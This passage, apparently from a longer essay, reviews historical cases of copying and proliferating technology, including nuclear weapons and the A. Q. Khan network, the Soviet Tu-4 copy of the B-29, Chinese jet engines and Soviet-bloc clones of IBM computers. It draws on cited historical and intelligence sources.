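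Unlike the wartime designers, they knew that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of published work on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics. So by the mid-1960s the basic design was effectively public, though no one had published it.

But the physicists never built anything. The project estimated that the plant to make the plutonium would cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. Three people could do the Los Alamos theorists' work of designing a bomb, but they would still have needed a plant like Hanford to produce the plutonium.

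### Skills that can die out

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi doubt that even a good design would help a country much, because they argue that making nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which can't be fully written down. If governments stopped designing weapons and the designers retired without training successors, this knowledge would disappear, and nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again would come closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

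Much of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence comes from the people who built the bombs. The Manhattan Project's physicists expected the design to be easy once they had the fissile material, so the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to bother joining Los Alamos. But the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. When MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American designers decades later, they insisted that their enormous computer programs could not replace human judgement. The country had only a few dozen fully experienced designers. Dennis adds that American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer.

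The slow Soviet and British copies are weaker evidence, because both countries were also short of fissile material, and it's hard to tell which problem delayed them more. Livermore's early history is more convincing. When the laboratory opened in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, and the country had plenty of plutonium. Their first two tests still failed, and one did not knock over the tower that held the bomb. However, the designers had deliberately tried something very different from the Los Alamos bombs, so they might have done better if they had copied them.

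MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that a group willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly, and they say South Africa did this to some extent. They therefore disagree less with the Livermore result than it first appears. The Nth Country physicists produced a credible design for a bulky bomb, while most of the skills MacKenzie and Spinardi worry about losing are for making reliable, modern ones. Dennis similarly concludes that without tacit knowledge a programme fails more often early on, costs more and takes longer, but doesn't stop.

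Tacit knowledge also tends to become less important with time. Dennis gives the example of a method for copying DNA. At first it worked only for technicians with "golden hands", but now any laboratory can use it by buying a machine. British machine tools had replaced apprentices' skills in much the same way.

### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it, as a gas, at very high speed. The same kind of machine can make the slightly enriched uranium that power stations need and the highly enriched uranium that bombs need. A company that makes fuel for power stations may therefore have much of what a weapons programme needs, but not the security of a weapons laboratory.

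Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium, was such a company. In May 1972 one of its Dutch subcontractors hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, records that within a week Khan's employers let him visit the enrichment plant at Almelo, though he had no clearance for it. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and that September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. Later that year Urenco's Dutch partner asked him to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges and left him alone with them for 16 days.

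Dutch intelligence suspected Khan early on, and in October 1975 his employer moved him to other work. In December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied parts and materials. The list may have been as useful as the blueprints, because it helped Pakistan buy what it couldn't yet make. Pakistan had already begun buying from European suppliers in August. Khan's laboratory first enriched uranium in April 1978, less than two and a half years after he left the Netherlands. By the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough enriched uranium for a weapon, and it tested its first bombs in 1998.

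Khan's technical knowledge of the machines also mattered. He combined theft, purchasing and hiring. The suppliers' goods were also harder to control than a finished bomb would have been. Governments had several chances to stop him. American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him because they wanted to keep watching him. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not received a proper summons. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 after learning about the enrichment plant. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, however, Washington needed Pakistan too much to impose meaningful sanctions.

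As Pakistan moved to a better centrifuge, Khan started to sell his spare parts for the old one. Western intelligence services apparently missed this completely because they believed he was buying only for Pakistan. Much of what follows comes from later confessions and investigations, and some of it remains uncertain.

- **Iran** reportedly received more than 2,000 components and sub-assemblies by 1995.
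- **Iraq** apparently got an offer in 1990 that included a bomb design, and turned it down because it suspected a trap.
- **North Korea** may have received old centrifuges and drawings, perhaps in exchange for missile technology. It denies having dealt with the network, according to Breivik and Toft, in *The A.Q. Khan network*.
- **Libya** bought 20 complete centrifuges and parts for 200 more in 1997, and three years later ordered parts for 10,000 of a newer model. Khan reportedly made over $100 million from Libya alone.

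By this stage the network could supply most of the components for an enrichment programme, as Breivik and Toft describe. Some of Libya's components came from a Malaysian factory that had signed a $13 million contract for 25,000 parts and later said it thought they were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003 Western authorities stopped a German ship, the *BBC China*, that was carrying parts for 1,000 centrifuges to Libya. Libya gave up its nuclear programme two months later. The following February Khan confessed on Pakistani television, and the president pardoned him.

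Libya had money, blueprints for a bomb and a supplier who promised it a complete system, but it never came close to building a weapon. Dennis thinks it is entirely unclear who in Libya could have used such a system, and notes that the country had already bought sophisticated Western weapons that no one in its forces could operate. Pakistan also bought many of its parts abroad, but it had Khan and a separate atomic energy commission whose scientists later built the country's first weapons.

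Urenco's technology spread from the first outside country that obtained it to several others, as one witness had predicted British machinery would. In 2004, the Dutch government told parliament that the technology had apparently reached Libya and North Korea as well as Pakistan and Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*.

### Why there are only nine nuclear states

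In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Only five of them built their first bomb after he spoke. South Africa also built a few bombs but dismantled them around 1990.

Secrecy can't explain why so few states have nuclear weapons, since the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had worked out a bomb design from library books by 1966. Fissile material remained much harder to get, and the National Security Archive still calls access to it the most significant barrier to new nuclear states. Making it takes large, expensive plants, and inspectors can weigh it and account for it. Some people want to treat AI chips similarly for these reasons.

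The inspections rest on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. A government can still cheat. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme for years while inspectors visited the sites it had declared, and North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. But a government that cheats has to build its plants in secret, which is slower and more expensive, and it risks discovery before it has a weapon.

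India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Afterward, the main nuclear exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to sell certain items only under conditions. Khan's purchases showed that many parts could still get past such rules if they also had ordinary industrial uses. The rules probably did more to stop governments from selling whole plants than to stop traders from selling components.

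Alliances reduced the demand for nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could have built them, but both had American protection and a lot to lose by angering the United States. South Korea and Taiwan did start weapons programmes, and the United States pressed them to stop. The Soviet Union likewise kept its European allies from building their own weapons. This kind of containment is very different from Groves's, because most of the countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them.

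It's hard to say how much each of these measures helped, or how many countries would have built bombs without them. In 1946 Bethe and Seitz considered what it would take for Russia, France, China, Argentina, Sweden or Switzerland to make atomic weapons. The first three went on to build them. Sweden and Switzerland seriously considered building them and then gave up, and in Sweden many politicians had decided the country was better off without nuclear weapons.

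## The Soviet copy of the B-29 and China's work on jet engines

An atomic bomb was of limited use to the Soviet Union without an aircraft to carry it, and in 1945 the country had almost nothing suitable. It had 32 serviceable four-engined bombers, all of an outdated and unreliable type, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R.* The United States had the B-29 Superfortress, the most advanced heavy bomber of the war. It cost about $3 billion to develop and build, more than the Manhattan Project, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). The Soviets asked for B-29s several times under Lend-Lease, the American wartime military aid programme, but Washington always refused.

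In 1944 three B-29s made emergency landings near Vladivostok after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan and didn't want to provoke Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the aircraft. The crews eventually got home through Iran. Washington did not press hard for the bombers' return because it wanted to stay on good terms with Moscow.

### How the Soviets copied the B-29

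On 22 June 1945 Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to produce an exact copy of the B-29 within two years. Tupolev was already working on a long-range bomber of his own, which he thought could outperform the B-29, but Stalin cancelled it. Stalin wanted an exact copy because changing one part would mean changing others, and each change would take time.

Tupolev's team took one B-29 apart, kept a second on the ground for reference and flew the third to train pilots and collect data. They also took parts from a fourth, which had crashed. They measured, weighed and photographed each piece of the dismantled aircraft and worked out what it was made of, then gave it to a design team to reproduce. A thousand draughtsmen made 40,000 detailed drawings of the aircraft's parts, which numbered about 105,000.

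Tupolev had to coordinate 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and institutes. He persuaded the government to have each ministry name a senior official who would explain any late or faulty parts to Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief. A factory in Kazan was the first to build the aircraft, called the Tu-4, and factories in Kuibyshev and Moscow joined later.

The Tu-4 first flew on 19 May 1947, just under two years after Stalin's order. The B-29 had first flown in September 1942, so the American lead was about four years and eight months. When three Tu-4s flew over Moscow that August, Western observers assumed they were the B-29s the Soviets had interned. Then a passenger version flew past. It could not have been one of those bombers, so the Soviets had to be building their own. They eventually had 845 Tu-4s, according to Smithsonian magazine.

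### What they had to change

The B-29's skin was mostly 1/16 of an inch (1.5875 mm) thick, and Soviet mills could not roll aluminium to that thickness. Tupolev's engineers worked out how strong each piece needed to be and used metric sheet 0.8 to 1.8 mm thick. The finished aircraft was only about 1% heavier than the original. The engineers also had to compromise on the electrical wiring, because thicker metric wire adds weight and thinner wire loses more voltage.

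The Soviets used their own engine in the Tu-4 instead of copying the B-29's. Soviet factories had built American Wright engines under licence for years, and the designer Arkadiy Shvetsov had a suitable engine descended from them. It overheated at first, as the B-29's had. The Tu-4 also had Soviet 23 mm cannon in place of American machine guns. The Soviets couldn't make tyres big enough for the landing gear, so they sent agents to buy them on the war surplus market in the West.

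Soviet engineers copied the remote-controlled gun system, in which analogue computers aimed the turrets. Western observers had thought this was beyond Soviet industry. Tupolev's team also reproduced a repair patch on the fuselage, and one of his deputies later explained that such details protected them from accusations of disobeying Stalin. Stories that the team mindlessly copied everything, including battle damage, leave out this motive.

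Capturing the B-29 saved the Soviets a lot of design work, but the aircraft would have been little use to a country without aluminium mills, engine factories and a designer who had built large bombers. The Soviet Union had all of these, and the police could force hundreds of suppliers to put the copy first.

The Soviet copy, the Tu-4, was useful for only a few years. The United States spent heavily on air defences partly because the Tu-4 could reach Chicago or New York, though only on a one-way mission. By the time a Tu-4 carried out the first Soviet airdrop of an atomic bomb, in October 1951, jets had made both it and the B-29 obsolete. The American B-47 jet bomber first flew in December 1947, seven months after the Tu-4, and the Soviets began retiring their copies around 1954.

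### The engines Britain sold

The MiG-15, the fighter that did most to show that the B-29 was obsolete, had a British-designed engine. In 1946 the British government let Rolls-Royce sell Nene and Derwent jet engines to the Soviet Union, and deliveries continued into 1947. Britain needed the trade, and ministers thought the engines were no longer very secret. The Nene produced about 5,000 pounds of thrust, more than twice as much as the German wartime designs the Soviets were then copying.

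Soviet engineers took the Nene engines apart and put a copy into production without a licence. The MiG-15 fighter first flew with a Nene in December 1947 and was shooting down B-29s over Korea within about three years. The US Navy's Panther fighters also flew in Korea with Nenes built under licence.

The Soviets were working on jet engines of their own, so they would probably have had a good one eventually. But Britain sold them a finished engine, the Nene, that they were well able to copy. It had a simple compressor, and its turbine blades were solid metal. The hardest part to copy was the heat-resistant alloy for the blades, and Soviet metallurgists could analyse samples of it.

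In 1975 Rolls-Royce sold China a licence for the Spey, a more advanced engine, with drawings and technical help. China had assembled and tested some by 1980, but didn't certify a version made entirely at home until about 2003, partly because the programme had little money and the aircraft that needed the engine was late. Even so, China took more than ten times as long as the Soviets had with the Nene, despite getting much more help.

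### Why modern engines are harder to copy

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to turn a turbine, which drives the compressor. Modern fighters use turbofans, in which the turbine also drives a large fan at the front. Hotter gas gives an engine of the same size more power, and in the best engines the gas is hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades.

The blades survive because air flows through tiny passages inside them and a thin ceramic coating keeps out some of the heat. Spinning also puts enormous force on them. Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and when it is hot and under load it slowly stretches and cracks where the crystals meet, so the best blades are each made as a single crystal.

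A foundry makes a single-crystal turbine blade by pouring molten nickel alloy into a ceramic mould and slowly drawing the mould out of the furnace, so that the metal solidifies from the bottom up. A narrow spiral at the bottom lets only one crystal grow into the blade. If the metal cools too fast or unevenly, other crystals form and the blade is scrap.

A rival with a captured blade can cut it open, measure the passages and analyse the alloy and the coating. But he can't easily tell from the blade how fast the foundry cooled it or how many others it had to throw away. Nor can he tell which small flaws are harmless and which will destroy the engine after 500 hours. The manufacturer learned this by testing engines for thousands of hours, sometimes until they broke, and the rival will have to do much of the same testing. (The lithography machines that print computer chips are hard to copy for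 similar reasons.)

The engine must also be extremely reliable. In The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the researchers Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli say even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. If that means one failure in every 1,000 flights, an air force with 100 such fighters, each flying 150 times a year, would have 15 engine failures a year.

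### China's fighter engines

China approved its first modern fighter turbofan, the WS-10, in 1987 and certified it in 2005, according to Air Power Asia's *Why China Pulled Ahead of India in Fighter Jet Engine Race* (2026). The first single-crystal blades often failed because of impurities and internal cracks. China SignPost (2011), a newsletter on the Chinese economy and military, still called the failure to mass-produce good jet engines an "enduring Achilles heel" of Chinese military aviation.

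By then, the engine had started to replace Russian ones in frontline fighters, but it was not very reliable. At one point, the Chinese engines in the J-11, a copy of the Russian Su-27 fighter, reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 for the Su-27. Air Power Asia describes the WS-10 as still rather unreliable in 2017.

China had plenty of money and information. It spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, according to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), an article in *International Security*. It had also bought foreign engines to study, hired foreign engineers and stolen a great deal of data. Yet the WS-15, a more powerful engine for its J-20 stealth fighter, exploded during a ground test in 2015, and three years later engineers reportedly still did not know the main cause of the engine's problems.

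China has made a lot of progress since then. It began fitting improved WS-10s to new J-20s sometime around 2019 to 2021, and most of its new fighters now have Chinese engines. In 2023 a Chinese engine official reportedly said the problems with mass-producing the WS-15 had been solved, and J-20s have since flown with it. Independent figures for the engine's reliability are hard to find. A senior executive at GE Aerospace, an American engine maker, told FlightGlobal that Chinese engines were "catching up" but were still less capable and needed more overhauls.

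The WS-10 thus took about 25 years to go from approval to widespread use. The F-22, the American stealth fighter, entered service in 2005 with an engine in the same class as the WS-15, so China seems to be about twenty years behind in that class, and GE is already working on engines for the next generation of fighters. But even a late success is not guaranteed. India started on a fighter engine at about the same time as China and still has none in service.

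The delay also hurt China less than it might have, because Russia sold it engines in the meantime. An American ban on engine exports could not have grounded the Chinese air force while Russia was supplying it.

### Is it an advantage to be second?

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in the 1950s that a backward country could industrialise unusually fast because it could borrow technology that richer countries had spent decades developing. The further behind it was, the more there was to borrow. But he thought that banks or the state had to raise the money, and that a reliable industrial workforce was hard to create. International relations scholars have often applied a simpler version of this "advantage of backwardness" to weapons, assuming that rising states can copy them cheaply.

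Gilli and Gilli argue that this used to be true but no longer is. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and each can interfere with others in ways that are hard to predict. They think this complexity has made copying harder for two reasons.

The first is that the copier needs far more before it can start. A car factory could switch to aircraft engines in the First World War, but the laboratories, test equipment and machine tools for a modern fighter have few civilian uses. Soviet spies obtained information on how to make quiet American submarine propellers, for example, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. (The Soviets later got round this by illegally buying better machines from Toshiba in Japan, with computer controls from Norway.)

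The other reason is that the knowledge is now spread over large organisations and is often tacit. Slater could memorise most of what he needed to build a spinning mill, but more than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, America's newer stealth fighter, and a defector could reveal only a fraction of what they knew. Even the original maker can lose this kind of knowledge. The United States spent ten years and more than $90 million relearning how to make Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and nearly all the experts had left.

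The Gillis test their argument by comparing Germany's response to HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete, with China's response to the F-22.

| | Germany and the *Dreadnought* | China and the F-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Original enters service | 1906 | 2005 |
| Copier's military spending | Doubled, 1890–1916 | Rose about tenfold, 1991–2017 |
| Access to foreign secrets | Limited, and often ignored | About 50 terabytes of stolen data and a crashed F-117 stealth aircraft |
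| Result | Comparable ships in three to five years | J-20 enters service in 2017, still inferior in 2019 |

China did not catch up faster than Germany had, though it should have if copying had become easier. Its J-20 fighter took about twenty years to develop, roughly as long as the F-22, and had underpowered engines and features that made it easier to detect from the sides and rear.

Some of the difference between Germany's and China's speed may be due to how far behind each country's industry was when it started, rather than to the complexity of the weapon. Germany was new to building large warships, but Krupp already made better armour than British firms did, and German chemists made better propellant. China in the 1990s had experience only with Soviet aircraft designs from the 1950s and 1960s. The Gillis also count China's twenty years from the start of its own project, but Germany's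 three to five from the *Dreadnought*. If we count both from when the original entered service, China took twelve years, which is still much longer than Germany took, and its aircraft was worse than the original.

The Tu-4 also doesn't fit well with an argument based on the number of parts. It had about 105,000 in 1947, far more than the Gillis' figures would suggest for that time, and the Soviets copied them in two years. Part counts depend on what is counted, and a bomber is much bigger than a fighter. But a threefold increase in parts doesn't seem enough to explain why copying would take twenty years instead of two. Tighter tolerances, software and the need for test data probably explain more of the difference.

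The Gillis estimate that China saved only 14–20% per aircraft, but their own figures of $100–120 million for a J-20 and about $143 million for an F-22 imply a saving of 16–30%. Lower Chinese wages could account for some of that saving, and we can't tell from these prices how much China saved on research.

### Does the copy have to be as good?

The article led to a debate in the same journal, published as *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), Robert Farley, who writes on military technology, accepted the argument for very advanced systems. But he objected that many of the weapons people worry about are much easier to master, such as cruise and ballistic missiles, which many industrialised countries can build.

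A rival may not need to match the F-22 if it can destroy the airfields and tankers that the F-22 depends on. Gilli and Gilli accept that weapons that can do this can cancel out an advantage, but argue that a country still needs aircraft like the F-22 if it wants to control the air or project power far from home.

Recent events give both sides some support. In May 2025 Pakistan used Chinese-built J-10C fighters against India, and American officials told Reuters that the fighters had shot down at least one French-built Rafale. China's long-range missiles and Pakistan's use of radar and data links probably mattered more than the quality of the J-10C's engine. In December 2024 two new Chinese stealth aircraft appeared in public, and neither looks like a copy of any American aircraft. One of them has three engines, which some analysts take as a sign that China still lacks engines powerful enough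 for the aircraft to need only one or two.

The Gillis argued that China could not catch up at a fraction of the cost and time, not that it would fail. They seem to have been right about engines. But China now has fighters that other air forces must take seriously, partly because it accepted engines that needed more maintenance.

### Airliner engines and the Xu Yanjun case

China depends on foreign companies much more for airliner engines than for fighter engines. Fuel consumption and years of trouble-free service matter even more in an airliner than in a fighter. China's dependence makes airliner engines an obvious target for spies.

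Xu Yanjun, an officer in China's Ministry of State Security, wanted to know how GE Aviation (now GE Aerospace) made fan blades and casings from composite materials, which are lighter than metal. American prosecutors said no other company had managed to copy this technology. In 2017 Xu's contacts invited a GE engineer to give a paid talk at a university in Nanjing. Xu met him there under a false name and later began asking for technical details.

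By then the FBI had found out about the trip, and the engineer agreed to cooperate. With GE's help, he sent Xu a harmless document marked as confidential. Xu asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop and arranged to meet him in Europe to copy them. Belgian police arrested Xu when he arrived in April 2018, and Belgium extradited him to the United States, where a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022. He returned to China in a prisoner exchange two years later.

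The files would have given China much of the design, but it would still have had to learn to make the blades consistently and prove to regulators that they were safe. China is developing its own engine for its main new airliner, the C919, which for now uses engines from CFM, a joint venture of GE and the French company Safran. China had been able to turn to Russia for fighter engines, but it had no Russian substitute for the CFM engines when the United States suspended their export in 2025. But China had restricted its own exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers needed, and Washington let the engine shipments resume within about two months.

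## IBM's computers, copied in the Soviet bloc and by commercial rivals

Much of a computer's value is in its programs, which anyone with a tape drive can copy perfectly, whereas a jet engine depends on metal parts that few foundries can make. From the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies built computers to run IBM's programs. American and Japanese companies did the same, and in the 1980s others copied IBM's personal computer. Some of these copiers could buy the same components as IBM and others had to make their own, so comparing them gives some idea of how much a good design is worth by itself.

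### System/360

In April 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of six computers from small to very large. Until then, most computer models had their own instruction set, the list of basic operations (add, compare, fetch from memory) that programs are built from. A company that outgrew its machine had to rewrite its programs for the next one. The System/360 models all shared one instruction set. According to Invention & Technology's *The Ancient History of System/360*, this was the first product family that let a business grow from the smallest machine to the largest without the enormous expense of rewriting its programs.

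Microcode, a layer of very small steps stored inside the machine, let a cheap model and an expensive one share an instruction set. When a program had to multiply two numbers on a small 360, the microcode broke the job into steps that the machine's simple circuits could manage. The largest models had the same instructions wired in, which was faster.

IBM could hardly keep the instruction set secret, since customers needed it to write programs. It was protected instead by the amount of software that ran only on the 360. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of the main operating system (the program that runs other programs and manages the memory, disks and printers), later guessed that writing it took 5,000 person-years. Customers wrote far more software of their own. By 1970 IBM had built more than 35,000 of these machines, according to Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology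 Transfer*. To switch to a rival's better computer with a different instruction set, all those customers would have had to rewrite their software.

A rival's computers could use IBM's instruction set and still not run IBM customers' programs unchanged. The American company RCA launched a family of such computers in 1965 with its own operating system, so customers had to convert their programs to switch from IBM. RCA gave up making computers in 1971.

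### Why the Soviet Union chose IBM's design

Soviet computing had started well with MESM, which ran in 1951 and was the first computer in continental Europe to store its own programs. But as Goodman describes, Soviet planners long regarded computers as tools for scientists, and by the mid-1960s the country had very little software for anything else. The factories offered almost no service, so users repaired and modified the machines themselves. As a result, two computers of the same model might not run the same program.

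The Soviets' own family of compatible computers, the Ural-10 series, appeared in 1965. The machines were hard to program and poorly suited to record-keeping, and Goodman doubts that the factory built even 1,000. Soon afterwards, another Soviet ministry tried to use IBM's instruction set on its own machines and failed, partly because its circuits weren't good enough.

It isn't clear when the Soviet government decided to copy IBM. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, reports that a very senior Soviet scientist had leaked the decision about ten years earlier, which would be almost as soon as IBM announced the 360. The official history dates the decision to December 1969, when the Soviet Union signed an agreement with Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland. They named the project the Unified System (ES EVM in Russian), but most people called the machines Ryad, meaning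 "row" or "series". Davis and Goodman (1978), in *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers*, say the project effectively reverse engineered the 360.

The East Germans, who were already copying IBM, argued for its design. Some of their partners wanted a design from inside the bloc, partly out of national pride. The bloc chose IBM's design because of the huge supply of IBM software and because Eastern European users had had good experience with IBM's machines. Copying a product that already worked also seemed much less risky than inventing one.

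### How they copied it

The Soviets secretly acquired an unknown number of 360s in the mid-to-late 1960s, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977), and East Germany secretly obtained at least major parts of one. They also had legal sources. The Soviet Union had openly bought some IBM machines, so its programmers could take part in SHARE, a club whose members swapped programs and advice. Much of IBM's software was effectively in the public domain. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) concludes that IBM's documents, both published and confidential, helped the copiers more than its hardware did.

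East Germany tried to copy the hardware anyway. Its engineers took IBM's equipment apart, measured it and analysed the circuits, and needed at least 7,000 person-years to reach production prototypes. The Soviets mostly copied the overall design and built their machines from components they already knew how to make.

Those components caused a lot of trouble. Soviet engineers tried to reproduce a popular series of chips from Texas Instruments, and their first circuit diagrams were identical to the originals. But American factories used a gold treatment to make the transistors switch quickly. The Soviets apparently couldn't do this well enough, so they added an extra transistor to each circuit. (Tupolev's engineers had made similar changes when they couldn't get American sheet metal.)

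The designers of one large model, the ES-1050, used 12-layer circuit boards. Western journals had praised such boards, but American designers had since turned away from them because so many came out faulty, and typically used no more than four layers for that kind of board. The CIA thinks the Soviets may not have noticed this change. People rarely publish articles saying they have stopped doing something, so someone who copies from published work can easily pick up an idea that its inventors have dropped.

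Copying IBM's software helped the Soviet bloc less than it might seem. IBM had written its microcode for circuits that ran at different speeds from those in the Ryad machines, so it was practically useless on them. The operating systems were more useful, but Western experts thought that the Soviet bloc took about as long to duplicate them as IBM had taken to write them. Mansfield found that imitating ordinary products took only about 70% as long as developing them. The copiers kept running into small differences between their hardware and IBM's, and young programmers hated the tedious work of adapting somebody else's code. IBM's people had also learned from experience how to put a big system together and test it, which the manuals didn't teach. The Soviet versions kept IBM's commands in English, and some operators had to work with a dictionary beside them.

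### How far behind they were

The partners had planned to start production in 1970. The first small batch went back to the Minsk factory for redesign within two months, and serial production began only in late 1972. A senior planning official had hinted that 12,000 to 15,000 Ryads would be available between 1971 and 1975, but the bloc built about 1,700, nearly all of them smaller models.

The Soviet bloc's copies weren't very reliable. Components overheated, and dust got into the disk drives. There were reports of fires at some sites, perhaps because of the material in the circuit boards. The CIA found that Soviet computers ran for 11 or 12 hours a day, while Western users thought a computer had to run for 16 to 18 to pay for itself. It also found that each Soviet computer needed two and a half to three times as many people to operate it as a Western one.

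The best copy was East Germany's ES-1040. It ran an unmodified IBM operating system, while Hungarian engineers couldn't get an IBM program to work on the Soviet ES-1020. An American manufacturer examined an ES-1040 and reportedly found it highly reliable. East Germany had good engineers and much closer contact with West German firms than its partners did.

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compares the dates on which the two countries first delivered similar products.

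| Type of product | Soviet lag in late 1984 |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| Minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Mainframes (large computers such as the 360) | 7–8 years |
| Magnetic disk drives | About 10 years |
| Supercomputers | None yet; the first American one dates from 1976 |

These dates understate how far behind the Soviets were, because a country can deliver one machine long before it can make thousands of good ones. The CIA estimated that the gap in mainframes was about four years longer when it accounted for quality and quantity.

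The Soviet lag in mainframes stayed about the same from the copies of the 360 to those of its successor, System/370. But copying each generation took at least seven years, and IBM began delivering the 370 about six years after the 360, so IBM's customers already had the next computer by the time a Soviet factory got its copy of the previous one.

The minicomputers did better. The SM-3 and SM-4 were copies of the PDP-11, a popular small computer from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), and could run its software without changes. Production volume was still a problem. DEC had almost 100,000 PDP-11s installed by the end of 1981, while the Soviet factories were hoping to reach 1,000 a year.

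The Soviets then sought DEC's larger VAX computers. DEC's engineers knew this, and in the 1980s they etched a message in clumsy Russian onto a VAX chip. It said, roughly, that the VAX was for those who care enough to steal the very best.

### Did copying kill better Soviet designs?

Many Soviet engineers thought the decision was a disaster. Sergei Lebedev, who had built MESM and then the much more powerful BESM-6, opposed it. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, officials had originally put his institute in charge of the new family. Bashir Rameev, who designed the Ural machines, also objected and eventually left the project. Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (2010) describes the personal and bureaucratic struggles at length. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who thought the 360 was badly designed, later called the Soviet decision America's greatest victory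 in the Cold War.

Their best argument is that a country that copies IBM's design can't easily stop, because its programs then depend on IBM's instruction set. Its next computer has to follow IBM's next one, including its mistakes. The CIA expected this. It also noted that the Soviets had made no significant improvements to the IBM software they translated, partly because few of them understood why IBM had built it that way.

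The counterargument is that the Soviet Union had little computing of its own to lose, at least in business. The BESM-6 was a fine scientific machine, ten times as fast as any other Soviet computer in serial production until 1973. But the American CDC 6600 was much more powerful and came out slightly earlier. Goodman adds that poor memory and unreliable disks and printers held back the BESM-6, like every other Soviet computer. A better instruction set wouldn't have fixed any of that. Before Ryad, he writes, card readers shredded the cards, and magnetic tapes were so bad that users went through one backup copy after another.

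Copying also didn't stop Soviet work on other computers. Ryad was less than a fifth of Soviet computer production by value in 1975, and Lebedev's institute went on to build the Elbrus, a machine with up to ten processors working together. But most of the Elbrus computers that one source knew of had only one processor, perhaps because nobody could get the operating system to handle more.

The Soviets probably got usable office computers sooner by copying. They may have lost expertise as a result, though that is harder to measure. Some of the engineers who spent a decade translating IBM's manuals would have learned to build their own systems if they had been doing that instead.

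### CoCom and the Farewell papers

From 1950 the United States and its allies tried to coordinate their export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its members included Japan and most of NATO. They agreed on lists of goods they would not sell to communist countries without permission, starting with weapons and nuclear equipment and later including many civilian products with military uses. No treaty bound them, and each government enforced the lists under its own laws. Toshiba's sale of milling machines was the most notorious breach.

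CoCom allowed exceptions. According to Time's *Computer Games*, the Soviet airline Aeroflot bought two American Univac computers in 1975, at about $5 million each, to handle reservations on international flights. The Soviets also bought whole factories. In 1976 a Japanese company handed over a plant in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, a type that resists radiation, with enough documents to build more plants like it. The company stopped making plated-wire memory the same year. The CIA reports that the plant should have produced 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, less than 5% of its capacity. The shortfall was due to poor Soviet metal rather than the Japanese equipment.

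In 1981, Western governments learned how organised the rest of the effort was when Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer in the directorate that handled stolen technology, began passing documents to French intelligence. The French gave him the code name Farewell, and he supplied about 4,000 documents. They showed that the Soviet military industries submitted lists of what they wanted each year. A commission ranked the requests and paid for them, spies collected the items, and the industries reported how much they had saved.

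France shared the papers with the United States. According to Gus Weiss, the White House official who proposed the plan, the CIA then arranged for Soviet buyers to receive faulty chips, turbine designs and factory plans. Little evidence has ever supported a later claim that sabotaged software blew up a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. But a country that knows some of its stolen goods are faulty has to check all of them, as Stalin's physicists had done with the bomb papers, and the checking uses up much of the time that stealing saves.

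### What spying was worth to East Germany

Historians can rarely measure the value of espionage, because the spies' records are secret and there is nothing to compare the results with. East Germany is an exception because a database of what its foreign intelligence service collected survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses that database to estimate the effect of industrial spying on the economy.

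The method is clearest in the working paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017). The database lists 189,725 pieces of information from informants between 1970 and 1989, with the date, the source's code name and some keywords. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match each piece to an industry, then measured each industry's total factor productivity, which is how much it produces from a given amount of labour and capital, in East and West Germany. If spying worked, the productivity gap between the two countries should have closed faster, or widened more slowly, in industries that had recently received more stolen information.

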